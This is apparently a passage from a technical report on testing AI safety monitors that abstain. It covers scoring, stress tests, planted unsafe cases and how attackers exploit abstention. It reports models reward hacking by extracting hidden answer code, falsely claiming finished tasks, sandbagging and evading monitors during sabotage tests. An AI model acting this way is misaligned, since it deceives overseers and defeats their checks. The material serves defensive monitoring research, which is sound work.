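Dror and Scurich (2020), in *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science*, take a middle position, in which an inconclusive decision is correct if the evidence is inconclusive and incorrect if the evidence was good enough for a verdict. In a reply, Biedermann and Kotsoglou say that the main distortion the paper describes is the failure to count these incorrect decisions, called "erroneous inconclusive" decisions.

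I think this is right, and it means that a test needs two answer keys, one for whether the bullets came from the same gun and one for whether the marks were good enough to tell. The second key is much harder to write. According to Weller and Morris's (2020) commentary on the paper, Dror and Scurich propose, among other things, having a panel of expert examiners decide this beforehand. But a panel can share the habits of the people it is grading, so if most examiners are too cautious, the panel may well approve of their caution.

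A monitor's abstentions can also be evidence about whether an output is safe. In the FBI data, examiners were inconclusive on 65 percent of the bullets from different guns but only 20 percent of those from the same gun, so an inconclusive result is some evidence that the guns were different. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern for cartridge cases. Similarly, in setting B, 4 percent of the undecided outputs are unsafe, compared with 1 percent of all outputs. A test report should therefore give the abstention rate separately for safe and unsafe outputs.

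### Testing the same case with and without the evidence

A test designer can often determine without a panel when an AI monitor should abstain. Suppose the full log of a coding session shows that the user asked the agent to delete a folder. The designer copies the log and removes the user's request from the copy. The monitor should certify the deletion in the original and abstain on the copy, and it gets a point only if it does both.

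A monitor that always abstains or never abstains scores zero. One that abstains at random on a share *A* of cases passes at most *A*(1 − *A*) of the pairs, which is never more than 25 percent. These limits hold for any mix of safe and unsafe cases.

The designer has to check that the missing line decides the case. If the agent wrote "deleting the folder as requested" a few lines later, the shortened log may still support a verdict. A high score on such pairs shows only that the monitor recognises the kinds of gap the designer created. The psychiatric test described earlier also included cases with enough evidence and cases with too little, and it showed that some models abstained too rarely and one abstained too often.

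### Comparing monitors at the same coverage

Most tests have only one answer key, so a comparison of monitors has to control for how often each one abstains. Zhang and colleagues compare a model that answers 5 percent of questions and gets 99 percent of those right with one that answers 80 percent and gets 90 percent of those right. The first gets far fewer of all questions wrong (0.05 percent against 8 percent), but the second gets far more right (72 percent against 4.95 percent). These figures don't show which model is better at abstaining, because the second might also reach 99 percent if it answered only the 5 percent of questions where its confidence was highest.

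The remedy described earlier is to compare error rates at matched coverage. For monitors, matching the certification rate is safer. Two monitors can both give verdicts on 90 percent of outputs while one certifies 88 percent of outputs and the other 60 percent. The second will usually have fewer false certificates because it issues fewer certificates.

A system can abstain at the right overall rate but on the wrong cases. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to decide whether to attempt a maths problem or pass it to a stronger system. One version chose to attempt 82.4 percent of the problems, close to the 81.8 percent it could solve. But only 79.0 percent of its decisions were right, compared with the 81.8 percent that would have been right if it had attempted every problem. Another training method raised the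 share of right decisions to 87.8 percent.

### The area under the curve

Choosing one coverage level can look arbitrary, so researchers often report the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages the error rate over all coverage levels, with lower values being better. AURC is convenient, but it has at least three defects that matter for monitors.

The area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, depends on both a monitor's accuracy and its ability to abstain on the right cases. If a monitor is wrong on a share *r* of cases and its confidence is pure noise, its area is *r*. If its confidence ranks every error last, its area is *r* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *r*). A monitor with a 5 percent error rate and meaningless confidence therefore has an area of 0.05, which is better than the 0.094 of a monitor with a 40 percent error rate and perfectly ranked confidence. Subtracting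 the best possible area for each monitor's error rate removes much of the effect of accuracy.

The area also depends heavily on the few cases with the highest confidence. Among 1,000 test cases, an error on the top-ranked case adds about 0.0075 to the area, because that case counts at every coverage level. An error on the case ranked 500th adds about 0.0007, so one wrong label at the top can add more to the area than ten real errors in the middle.

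Finally, most of the area under the curve comes from coverage levels that the operator would never choose. If reviewers can handle only 2 percent of the traffic, coverage must be at least 98 percent, and that range is only a fiftieth of the curve's width. The monitor with the smaller total area may have the higher error rate in that range. An operator who knows the usable range can average the error rate over that range alone.

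### Abstaining at random

Random abstention reduces the number of wrong verdicts but does not make the remaining ones more reliable. A fair test therefore compares a monitor against random abstention at the same rate. For example, abstaining at random on 1,000 of setting A's outputs would have left 36 of the 40 false certificates, whereas setting B has 12.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, applied this comparison to a simple monitor for agents that use simulated calendar, weather and medical tools. The monitor abstained when an agent's tool calls had produced two errors, or when the final answer contained a number that appeared in none of the tool results. Gurram ran each agent with and without the monitor, on 600 tasks for the two proprietary models and 300 for the three open-weight ones. The last three columns give wrong answers as a share of all tasks.

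| Agent | Abstained | No monitor | With monitor | Random abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.5% | 55.8% | 32.8% | 37.1% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 2.8% | 39.2% | 38.5% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.3% | 55.3% | 31.3% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.0% | 45.0% | 37.0% | 32.9% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 13.3% | 43.0% | 39.0% | 37.3% |

The monitor beat random abstention only for GPT-4o-mini, and only about 4 of the 23 percentage points there came from choosing the right cases. It did no better than chance on the three open-weight models, though it seems to help every agent if one compares only the third and fourth columns. Qwen2.5-7B's answers were right 29.9 percent of the time with the monitor running and 44.7 percent of the time without it.

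The rule for tool errors worked better than the rule for unsupported numbers. For GPT-4o-mini, 85 percent of the abstentions after tool errors replaced an answer that was wrong in the unmonitored run. For unsupported numbers, only 24 percent did, well below the 56 percent that random abstention would achieve. One reason was that the rule wrongly flagged list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported numbers.

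Even the small success with GPT-4o-mini depends on unreliable labels. The test's reference texts described the task ("Event deleted") but did not contain the right answer. Gurram counted an answer as right if it shared certain words with the reference text, except for the table's Gemini figures, which come from a language model acting as judge. Gurram then built a stricter check that compared the agent's tool calls and reported values with what the tools should have returned. On the same 306 runs, Gemini-2.0-Flash was right 63.4 percent of the time under word matching and 5.6 percent under the stricter check.

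Under the stricter check, GPT-4o-mini's advantage disappeared. The monitor abstained on 186 of the 475 tasks that Gurram could check, and the unmonitored run got 100 of those 186 wrong. Abstaining on 186 tasks at random would have caught about 130 errors, and chance would rarely move that number by more than ten. Some of the gap comes from comparing two separate runs, since two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini disagree on about 15 percent of labels. A tester can avoid this mismatch by applying the monitor to saved runs.

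In an earlier version, Gurram claimed that the monitor reduced invented answers on every model that called tools. Gurram withdrew the claim because the improvement reflected how often the monitor abstained. The experiment shows that a large fall in wrong answers can be almost worthless as evidence that a monitor works well. It covers only one set of rules and simulated tools, so it doesn't show that monitors in general abstain badly.

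### A score of 0.922 and no detections

Ranking scores such as AUROC don't depend on a threshold, so they avoid the problem of abstention rates but don't show how a monitor will perform at the threshold an operator has to use. Gao examined activation monitors in four settings, fixing each threshold on calibration data before opening the test data. The operator accepts false flags on at most 5 or 10 percent of safe cases.

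| Setting | What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Detected, 5% limit | Detected, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUP | The input is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| LASR | The model will refuse | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| AgentDojo | The agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.922 | 0 of 38 | 4 of 38 |
| ST-Web | The browser agent will fail its task | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

A monitor can have an AUROC of 0.922 and still detect no unsafe cases when the operator limits false alarms. Suppose a test has 100 safe cases and 38 unsafe ones. Six safe cases get the highest scores, and every unsafe case ranks above the other 94 safe ones, so the AUROC is 0.94. If the operator allows at most five false alarms, the threshold has to stay above the score of the sixth safe case, and the monitor detects none of the unsafe cases.

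Gao calculated the 0.922 on AgentDojo over single attempts, but counted detections over cases, each consisting of ten attempts at the same task. The 0.922 is also a secondary monitor's score. The main activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.803 over whole cases and detected two of the 38 at the 5 percent limit. At the 10 percent limit it detected 20, but it raised false alarms on 18.7 percent of the safe cases.

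A monitor can improve even when its ranking score falls. In the LASR setting, Gao retrained the monitor with an emphasis on low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10 percent limit it detected 81 percent of cases, up from 78 percent, with fewer false alarms. Gao treats this as a diagnostic because the test results were already known, and a similar attempt at the 5 percent limit made detection much worse.

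None of the four monitors met Gao's standard for a usable alarm, which included detecting at least 80 percent of cases at both limits. Gao doesn't conclude that activation monitors fail in general. Adding activations to a text-only monitor clearly improved detection at the 5 percent limit, from 38 to 64 percent in the MUP setting and from 61 to 72 percent in the LASR setting.

### When the test has no verdict

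The ST-Web test ended without a usable threshold because its 23 independent safe cases were too few for calibration. The AgentDojo test contained 38 unsafe cases, fewer than the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance. Gao labelled the evidence insufficient and did not add cases afterwards. Adding them would have made it possible to stop as soon as the result looked good.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, was in a similar position when it tried to estimate the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

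METR then had to decide how to score the cheating, and it had the same three options as the firearms researchers:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR published all three and said it considered none of them a robust measurement. Publishing only the standard method's figure would have hidden how much the result depended on one scoring decision.

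On a different question, METR did use other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. The judgment is only as strong as that evidence, and OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores and had the right to review METR's post before publication.

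## Testing under changed inputs, missing evidence and overload

A labelled test measures how a monitor performs under the conditions of that test. Those conditions may change once the monitor is in use. Customers may start writing in another language, a logging service may drop half its entries, or the reviewers who handle abstentions may go home. An operator can find out how the monitor performs in these situations by causing them deliberately before they happen in use.

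### Raising one stress in steps

The operator sets the thresholds on ordinary calibration cases and then leaves them unchanged. Retuning them at each step would give misleading results, because the monitor in use will still have its old thresholds when conditions change.

Next, the operator picks one stress and prepares several levels of it, for example by cutting the last 10, 30 and 60 percent from every log. At each level, the operator runs the same safe and unsafe outputs through the monitor and records the certification rate, false assurance rate, missed share and abstention rate. Using the same outputs keeps the base rate constant, so it cannot distort the false assurance rate.

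The table shows two invented monitors that each judge 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are unsafe. Both start from setting B in the earlier example.

| Invented example | Certification rate | False assurance rate | Missed share | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious monitor, no stress | 88% | 0.14% | 12% | 10% |
| Cautious monitor, mild stress | 75% | 0.15% | 11% | 23% |
| Cautious monitor, severe stress | 40% | 0.20% | 8% | 58% |
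| Overconfident monitor, no stress | 88% | 0.14% | 12% | 10% |
| Overconfident monitor, mild stress | 88.5% | 0.28% | 25% | 9% |
| Overconfident monitor, severe stress | 89% | 0.67% | 60% | 8% |

The cautious monitor becomes much less useful, but its abstentions rise before its wrong certificates do. Under severe stress it certifies 8 unsafe outputs, down from 12 at the start. Its false assurance rate still rises slightly because it certifies fewer than half as many outputs in total.

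The overconfident monitor certifies 60 of the 100 unsafe outputs under severe stress, yet it abstains less than before. An operator without labels sees only how often the monitor certifies, flags and abstains, and those rates barely change. The review queue also gets shorter, so the monitor may appear to have improved.

### A threshold carried over to new data

Every statistical guarantee described earlier assumes that the cases in use resemble the calibration cases. Kotte tested what happens when they do not. Language models picked out names in news text or answered trivia questions, with a confidence threshold meant to keep the error rate among their answers within 10 percent. Kotte then applied the same threshold to a different dataset, such as user-generated text full of unfamiliar names. The error rate exceeded 10 percent in 14 of 16 such transfers.

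Kotte also tried adaptive conformal inference, which tightens the threshold slightly after each error and loosens it slightly after every other case. This method also missed the target on 14 of the 16 transfers at each of the seven step sizes Kotte tried.

One reason is that the target was very hard to reach. The models were wrong on 40 to 84 percent of the new cases, so by the formula for the least possible abstention, they had to abstain on at least 33 to 82 percent of those cases to meet it. The few runs that met the target abstained on nearly every case.

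The updating method also counts an abstention as zero error, so for a monitor it would limit overall false assurance instead of the target's false assurance rate. At the main step size, it failed to meet even this easier limit on 11 of the 16 transfers.

The paper prints the updating rule backwards, so that errors loosen the threshold instead of tightening it. This is probably a mistake only in the text, because the method did well in Kotte's other tests. But if the software has the same mistake, we could learn little about updating from the failed transfers.

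Those other tests involved gradual change. When the cases arrived in their original order, such as news stories by date, a fixed threshold missed the target in 15 of 25 configurations and the updated threshold in only one. In another test, Kotte raised the share of difficult cases in steps. The fixed threshold's failures rose from 8 percent of configurations to 56 percent, while the updated threshold's stayed below 12 percent. Small corrections to the threshold presumably work when each change is small and the target remains achievable.

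A third method had no violations on the 16 transfers. As cases arrive, it runs a betting test, like the one described earlier, for each threshold, and abstains whenever it lacks the evidence to answer. On easier data it still answered 65 to 97 percent of cases. But it must be given the correct answer for every case, including those on which it abstained.

The updating method receives feedback only on the answers it gives. It receives none while it abstains, so it has to resume answering without evidence about the current cases. Kotte proves that under arbitrary change, a method with such limited feedback can guarantee the target only by never answering.

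For an AI monitor, full feedback means that someone eventually learns whether each output was safe, including the ones on hold. This is realistic if later events reveal it, as when a bank finds out which payments were fraudulent. If a reviewer has to judge every output, the monitor saves no work.

### The same system can show both patterns

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied small language models that choose from a fixed list of options, much as a monitor chooses a verdict. The researchers set thresholds to keep the error rate among the answers given to 10 percent or less, then tested the models on unfamiliar tasks.

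The smaller model's accuracy fell from 78.5 to 19.2 percent on bank customers' queries with 77 possible answers. In simulated streams of these queries, it abstained every time. Its accuracy fell to 46.5 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions, but it still answered 18 percent of the questions and got 27 percent of those wrong. The exam questions resembled the calibration data, and the model was confident in its mistakes. An operator who had tested only the bank queries would have thought the system safe under changed inputs.

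The signal behind the threshold made a large difference for the smaller model. Saeed and colleagues ran 27 tests per model, from nine changed datasets and three training runs:

| Rule for abstaining | Smaller model: tests over target | Smaller model: share answered | Larger model: tests over target | Larger model: share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top option | 15 of 27 | 43% | 5 of 27 | 56% |
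| Score learned from several uncertainty signals | 5 of 27 | 38% | 3 of 27 | 56% |
| Full SHIFT-JEV system | 4 of 27 | 33% | 6 of 27 | 60% |

The full system also applies a stricter threshold to unfamiliar inputs, but this had little effect. Five of its six failures on the larger model came from a single training run, so the comparison with the simpler score could easily have had the opposite result. At a 5 percent target, the full system had no failures, but only because it answered almost nothing.

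The fewest failures came from a much simpler rule. The researchers set one threshold on ordinary data and another on two deliberately different tasks, then applied the stricter threshold to every input. With the full system's score, this rule left three failures on the smaller model and two on the larger one. It also reduced the share answered on the larger model by about seven percentage points. The researchers noticed the rule only after seeing the results and present it as a finding that still needs confirmation.

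### Can an alarm detect the change?

Saeed and colleagues also tested alarms that monitor a whole stream of decisions. Each stream had 200 ordinary cases followed by 200 that could include changed ones. When all of the second 200 came from a new subject area, an alarm based on how far inputs were from known ones went off in at least 97 percent of streams, usually within about a dozen cases.

This alarm almost never detected a change in how common each correct answer was, because each input still looked ordinary and only the mix had changed. The equivalent for a monitor would be a sudden rise in a familiar kind of unsafe output. A test that compared the mix of the model's last 50 answers with the usual mix detected the change in 95 percent of streams for the smaller model and 99 percent for the larger one, after about 36 cases. It raised false alarms in 6 and 10 percent of unchanged streams,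 respectively, above the intended 5 percent.

An operator should therefore track unfamiliar inputs and the proportions of certificates, flags and abstentions, but neither will reliably reveal an overconfident monitor. In 50 outputs, the monitor in the invented example would abstain about five times without stress and about four times under severe stress, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

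An alarm also has to lead to a better decision. After an alarm, SHIFT-JEV applies its strict threshold to all inputs. On the exam questions, this reduced the share of streams that missed the target from 98 to 44 percent for the smaller model, but only from 100 to 84 percent for the larger one. On one other dataset, the smaller model answered fewer questions after the switch and missed the target more often.

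### A graded test from engineering

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) reports a stepwise test of twelve methods on seven engineering datasets. The methods predicted quantities such as the strength of concrete, each as a range meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time. Only one of the methods could abstain.

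The test had three levels. Test cases at the lowest level came from the same conditions as the training data. Those at the middle level were skewed towards one end of those conditions. Those at the highest level came from conditions with little or no training data, such as concrete older than any the methods had been trained on.

| | Same conditions | Skewed conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
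| Ranges containing the true value, 11 methods that always answer | 81–96% | 81–94% | 40–75% |
| Ranges containing the true value, method that can abstain | 96% | 95% | 88% |
| Abstention rate of that method | 5% | 22% | 85% |

The abstaining method gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new case, and abstains when it has too little evidence. Its results are close to the cautious pattern except on the older concrete, where it abstained 97 percent of the time and only 67 percent of its few remaining ranges contained the true value. A high abstention rate therefore doesn't prove that the remaining answers are safe. The 88 percent covers only the four datasets on which the method gave any answers under new conditions.

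A high abstention rate may not mean that conditions have changed. On a small dataset about yachts, the method abstained on 31 percent of cases from the same conditions as the training data, because it had too few calibration cases. An operator needs the abstention rate without stress to interpret the rates at later steps.

Lawal and colleagues also tested whether tuning a method on ordinary data helped it under stress. Gains on ordinary data carried over to the first two levels but were almost uncorrelated with results under new conditions (a correlation of 0.04). The monitor that scores best on ordinary data may therefore be a poor choice when conditions change severely.

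Even results under normal conditions can be too optimistic. In tests on sensor readings from many aircraft engines, one method's success rate on new engines fell from 96 to 90 percent when readings from the same engine were in both the training and calibration sets. Splitting the steps of one agent session between the two sets would be the same mistake with an AI monitor.

### Failed tools and missing reasoning

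A truncated log may lack the one line a monitor needs to judge an output. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, Guan, Wang and colleagues measured how much a monitor's success depends on what it can read. They showed a GPT-5 monitor only an agent's written reasoning, only its actions and final answers, or everything.

Each monitor's score was the share of cases with the targeted behaviour that it detected, multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly cleared. Random guessing gives 0.25. Monitors that read only the actions did much worse than those that read only the reasoning, and monitors that read everything generally did best. So a monitor developed on full records may fail badly when the reasoning is missing. The monitors had to answer yes or no, so the scores don't show whether they would have abstained if allowed.

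Some of the tests used tasks that the agent could not complete. In one set, Guan and colleagues asked about a chart but removed the image, and in two others every tool call failed. The agent counted as misbehaving if it claimed to have done the task or hid that it could not. The monitor missed more misbehaviour here than in the study's other misbehaviour tests, and the researchers found cases where the agent's reasoning contained no sign of the lie. They point out that falsely claiming to have finished a task takes very little thought, so the agent has no need to write a plan that a monitor could read.

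A simple software check can help when tools fail. If every search returned an error but the agent claims to have found results, software can compare that claim with the logged errors without reading the agent's reasoning. If the logging service drops the errors, this check won't work, and the monitor may receive only the agent's false report.

Reasoning can also be present but uninformative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) states that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

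OpenAI adds that its evidence comes largely from such adversarial tests and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But monitorability also fell in OpenAI's standard evaluations, according to the system card passages quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The Stack quotes the card as reporting that Astra has lower "full-context monitorability" than Sol at most output lengths, so giving the monitor more of the record may not make up for the loss.

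In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Better behaviour could explain the difference, but so could reasoning that contains less for a monitor to flag. The number of flags alone is not enough to determine how much each contributed.

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra still seems to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. This mitigates the problem, but it may not last. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes experts' concern about looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. The experts worry less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody can read a model's reasoning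 steps.

When an agent gives little reasoning, an operator could ask it to explain itself. In a preliminary experiment, Guan and colleagues asked agents follow-up questions and showed the monitor the new reasoning, which improved the monitor's score substantially in many tests. A monitor could request this before abstaining, although the follow-up gives an agent that is hiding something another chance to mislead it.

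### Testing that removal leads to abstention

The earlier test, which compares the monitor's output with and without the log line that decides the case, becomes stricter if the tester starts from two complete logs. In both, an agent deletes a folder. The logs differ only in whether the user asked for the deletion or forbade it. The monitor should certify the deletion the user asked for and flag the one the user forbade.

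When the tester removes the user's line, the two logs in each pair become identical, so a monitor that gives the same verdict to the same text must treat the safe and the unsafe deletion alike. If it certifies 30 percent of the shortened pairs, it certifies 30 percent of the unsafe deletions, and exactly half of its certificates are false. A more capable monitor could not lower that fraction, because the shortened logs don't show which deletion was safe.

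A full test needs some further versions of each log:

- In one, the tester marks the gap with a note such as "entries missing". In another, the tester closes the gap without a trace. Monitors will probably abstain more often when they see a note.
- In a control version, the tester removes a line that doesn't matter. The monitor should keep its original verdict, or it is merely reacting to gaps.
- For unsafe actions that the log proves by itself, the tester deletes the agent's reasoning or replaces it with something harmless. The monitor should still flag these.

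Testers can remove the evidence in steps, starting with the user's request, then the tool results, then the reasoning. If the monitor suddenly issues more certificates after one step, it needs the evidence removed at that step but doesn't detect its absence.

The pairs contain equal numbers of safe and unsafe deletions, whereas in real traffic nearly all deletions may be harmless. If fewer than one in 500 were unauthorised, the cost rule from the earlier example would favour certifying a deletion even when the user's request is missing. The operator has to decide in advance whether the request is required evidence, and score the monitor accordingly.

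In a related test, Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from the list, so that any answer was wrong. The full system abstained on only about 40 percent of these cases. For the larger model, the rate was 72, 14 and 38 percent in the three training runs. The detector of unfamiliar inputs did not help because it examined only the question, which had not changed.

### Surges, outages and timeouts

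Overload tests should run on a copy of the system with recorded traffic, because some tests will let unsafe outputs through. They test the fallback at least as much as the monitor.

To simulate a surge, the operator adds cases on which the monitor is known to abstain until there are more than the reviewers can handle. Waiting times should rise while system risk stays level. If the certification rate on the original cases rises as the queue grows, a person or a program is lowering the standard to clear the backlog.

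To test an outage, the operator disconnects the reviewers for a few hours. Held outputs should stay on hold, even if their time limit expires during the outage. The test should continue after the reviewers return, because they will face the backlog on top of the usual cases and may start to rush. The operator can put known unsafe outputs in the backlog to check whether the reviewers stop fewer of them than on a normal day.

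Timeouts are easier to overlook. Suppose the software gives the monitor ten seconds and releases any output not flagged by then. A slow check then has the same effect as a certificate, but may not appear in the monitor's statistics. If 1 percent of outputs time out and 4 percent of those are unsafe, releasing them adds 0.04 percentage points to system risk, equal to a third of the overall false assurance in setting B. Long agent sessions are likely to be the slowest to check and to have the most opportunities for something to go wrong.

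The operator can test how the system handles overload by slowing the monitor in steps and checking that the software records every timeout as an abstention. Automatic retries also need testing, because each retry adds work to a monitor that is already too slow.

These problems tend to occur together in a real surge, so the operator should test them together after testing each one separately. Heavy traffic slows the monitor, timeouts become abstentions, and the abstentions go to reviewers who are already behind.

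### Planting known-bad cases in live traffic

Stress tests on a copy of the monitor can't show whether someone has switched off the real one. To check this, the operator can plant known unsafe outputs in live traffic and record what happens to each one. The planted outputs must be harmless in practice. For example, a planted command can try to delete a folder that exists only for the test. The system must also remove each planted output before it reaches a user. Only the people running the test should be able to tell which outputs were planted.

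Planting cases that should raise an alert is a good way to detect total failure. A single planted case would have exposed the inactive monitors in the Hugging Face episode.

Planted cases can also detect a gradual decline. Suppose a monitor normally certifies 12 percent of planted cases, and the operator plants ten a day and investigates whenever the monitor certifies four or more of them. If the monitor hasn't declined, chance alone would trigger an investigation about once every six weeks. If the share it certifies rose to 60 percent, as it does for the overconfident monitor in the invented example, the operator would have about a 95 percent chance of noticing within a day. A rise to 25 percent would trigger an investigation on only about 22 percent of days, so it could take most of a week to notice.

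The operator can also trace each planted case through the system to see where a failure occurred. A planted output that the monitor flagged but the software still released points to a different fault from one that the monitor wrongly certified. The operator can plant a few incomplete logs to check that the monitor still abstains, and some unusual but safe outputs to check whether it has become too strict.

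Planted cases show what share of the planted problems a monitor misses, but they can't be used alone to calculate its false assurance rate. To estimate that rate, someone still has to review a random sample of real certificates.

Planted cases also become outdated. If the operator keeps using last year's examples, the monitor may catch them all while missing the same misconduct in a new programming language. The operator can keep the planted cases current by changing recent safe outputs just enough to make them unsafe, but the cases will still cover only the kinds of misconduct that somebody thought to plant.

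## Testing against people who exploit abstention

Someone who wants an unsafe output to pass will look for conditions that make a monitor fail and reuse any they find. A low average error rate on ordinary cases offers little protection against this.

There are three ways to exploit a monitor that abstains. An attacker may find an unsafe output that the monitor confidently certifies, so the output never reaches the fallback. An attacker may also overload the fallback with outputs on which the monitor abstains, and these outputs can be harmless. Finally, the operator may make the system abstain on chosen people or topics and claim that the system is uncertain.

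### Two ways to count an abstention under attack

To measure robustness, testers take a labelled case, search for changed versions, up to a set size of change, that make the classifier fail, and score it on the worst version found. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways to score a classifier that can abstain, or "reject".

*Robust error with free rejection* counts a case as a failure if the classifier misclassifies or abstains on the original input, or gives a wrong answer on any changed version. Abstaining on a changed version never counts as a failure, however small the change.

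*Total robust loss* also penalizes abstaining on a changed version, with a penalty that never increases with the size of the change. In its simplest form, abstaining counts as a full error if the change is below a fixed size and has no penalty otherwise.

Suppose two monitors both flag 100 unsafe outputs. Testers then reword each output without making it safe, and only one-word changes cause an abstention.

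| Invented example | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Some rewording gets a certificate | 10 | 20 |
| No rewording gets a certificate, but a one-word change causes an abstention | 60 | 5 |
| The monitor flags every version | 30 | 75 |
| Robust error with free rejection | 10% | 20% |
| Total robust loss | 70% | 25% |

Monitor A is better by the first measure and B by the second. Which measure matters more depends on the fallback. With the earlier penalties of 1,000 for a false certificate and 2 for an abstention, A's total penalty is 10,120 and B's is 20,010. But if an attacker has filled the queue and the software releases whatever nobody reviews, A lets through 70 unsafe outputs and B lets through 25.

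In Chen and colleagues' tests on photographs of house numbers, the ranking of two methods, CCAT and RCD, reversed when abstaining after tiny changes to the image counted as an error. When abstaining carried no penalty, CCAT had a robust error of 54.7 percent, compared with 66.2 percent for RCD. When those abstentions counted, CCAT's loss rose to 100 percent and RCD's stayed at 66.2 percent. The changes were smaller than one brightness level, which is finer than an ordinary image file can store, so this reversal may matter little in practice. But CCAT had the same weakness on handwritten digits, where the changes were about five brightness levels. It abstained on only 1.82 percent of the unchanged digits, yet for 99.3 percent of them some change of that size made it abstain.

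Chen and colleagues propose abstaining whenever a small change to the input would alter the answer. A monitor could do something similar by slightly rewording an output and checking whether its verdict changes. The best version of Chen and colleagues' method had a total robust loss of 38 percent on the house-number images, the lowest of the methods they compared. The loss rose to 81 percent when attackers could make changes twice as large as those it was trained to handle.

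Text has no equally natural way to measure the size of a change. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete paraphrase can preserve it. Anyone who applies these measures to a language-model monitor must first decide which changes leave the correct verdict the same, and have people check a sample of those changes.

### What robustness costs

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) prove in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* that a classifier that becomes more robust by abstaining more must do worse on ordinary inputs. They keep the boundary between the two classes fixed and enlarge the region around it where the classifier abstains. The nominal error is the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier misclassifies or abstains on. The adversarial error is the share of attacked inputs that it misclassifies, and abstentions don't count towards it.

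The proof compares the two errors before and after the region grows. The nominal error rises by the share of ordinary inputs that fall in the added region and that the classifier used to judge correctly. The adversarial error falls by the share of attacked inputs that fall there and that it used to misjudge. If the added region contains 300 of 10,000 ordinary outputs, all judged correctly before, and 40 of 100 attacked outputs, all misjudged before, the nominal error rises by 3 percentage points and the adversarial error falls by 40.

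Robustness therefore requires more abstentions but does not add wrong verdicts, and the increase in abstentions can be small. The proof also assumes that the added region contains some ordinary inputs. Chen and colleagues give an example where it contains none. Suppose a classifier judges every ordinary input correctly, every ordinary input is at least 0.75 units from the boundary, and an attacker can move an input by at most 1 unit. If the classifier abstains within 0.25 units of the boundary, it still judges every ordinary input correctly. An attacker can push an input at most 0.25 units past the boundary, where the classifier abstains. Changes of less than 0.5 units cannot force an abstention. Real data is rarely separated so cleanly, but a monitor that separates safe from unsafe outputs well should need fewer extra abstentions to be robust.

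### How abstention makes learning possible

Some learning problems are hopeless against an adversary unless the learner can abstain. Suppose every output has a score between 0 and 1, outputs above an unknown cut-off are unsafe, and the monitor learns the correct label after each verdict. An adversary can always choose an output whose score is between the highest known safe score and the lowest known unsafe one. Either label is possible for that output, so a monitor that must answer can make mistakes forever.

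Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, let a learner abstain when an adversary can insert any number of inputs into a stream of ordinary ones. The learner never finds out which inputs were inserted. Every mistake counts against it, but abstentions count against it only on ordinary inputs.

The cut-off example shows why this helps if the learner knows how ordinary scores are distributed. For each score in the gap, the learner chooses the label that, if correct, would leave more of the ordinary scores in the gap. If that label is wrong, the share of ordinary scores in the gap falls by at least half. After 20 mistakes, the gap contains fewer than one ordinary score in a million, so the learner can abstain on everything in it. Over a million inputs, the learner makes at most 20 mistakes and abstains on fewer than one ordinary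 input on average, however many inputs the adversary inserts.

For more complex rules, the number of mistakes depends on the VC dimension *d*, the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. For a cut-off, *d* is 1. Goel and colleagues prove a bound on total error that grows as *d*² log *T* for *T* inputs. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reduces the bound on mistakes to *d* log *T*. With *d* at 10 and a million inputs, its formula allows about 480 mistakes and an average of two abstentions on ordinary inputs.

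A learner that does not know the ordinary distribution does much worse. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) prove that its mistakes and ordinary abstentions together must grow at least as fast as √*T* in the worst case, even when *d* is 1. For a million inputs, √*T* is 1,000. Blanchard and colleagues show that the learner can trade one kind of error for the other if the adversary chooses its inputs in advance. Ignoring constant factors, it could make 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 ordinary abstentions, or 32 mistakes and 32,000 ordinary abstentions.

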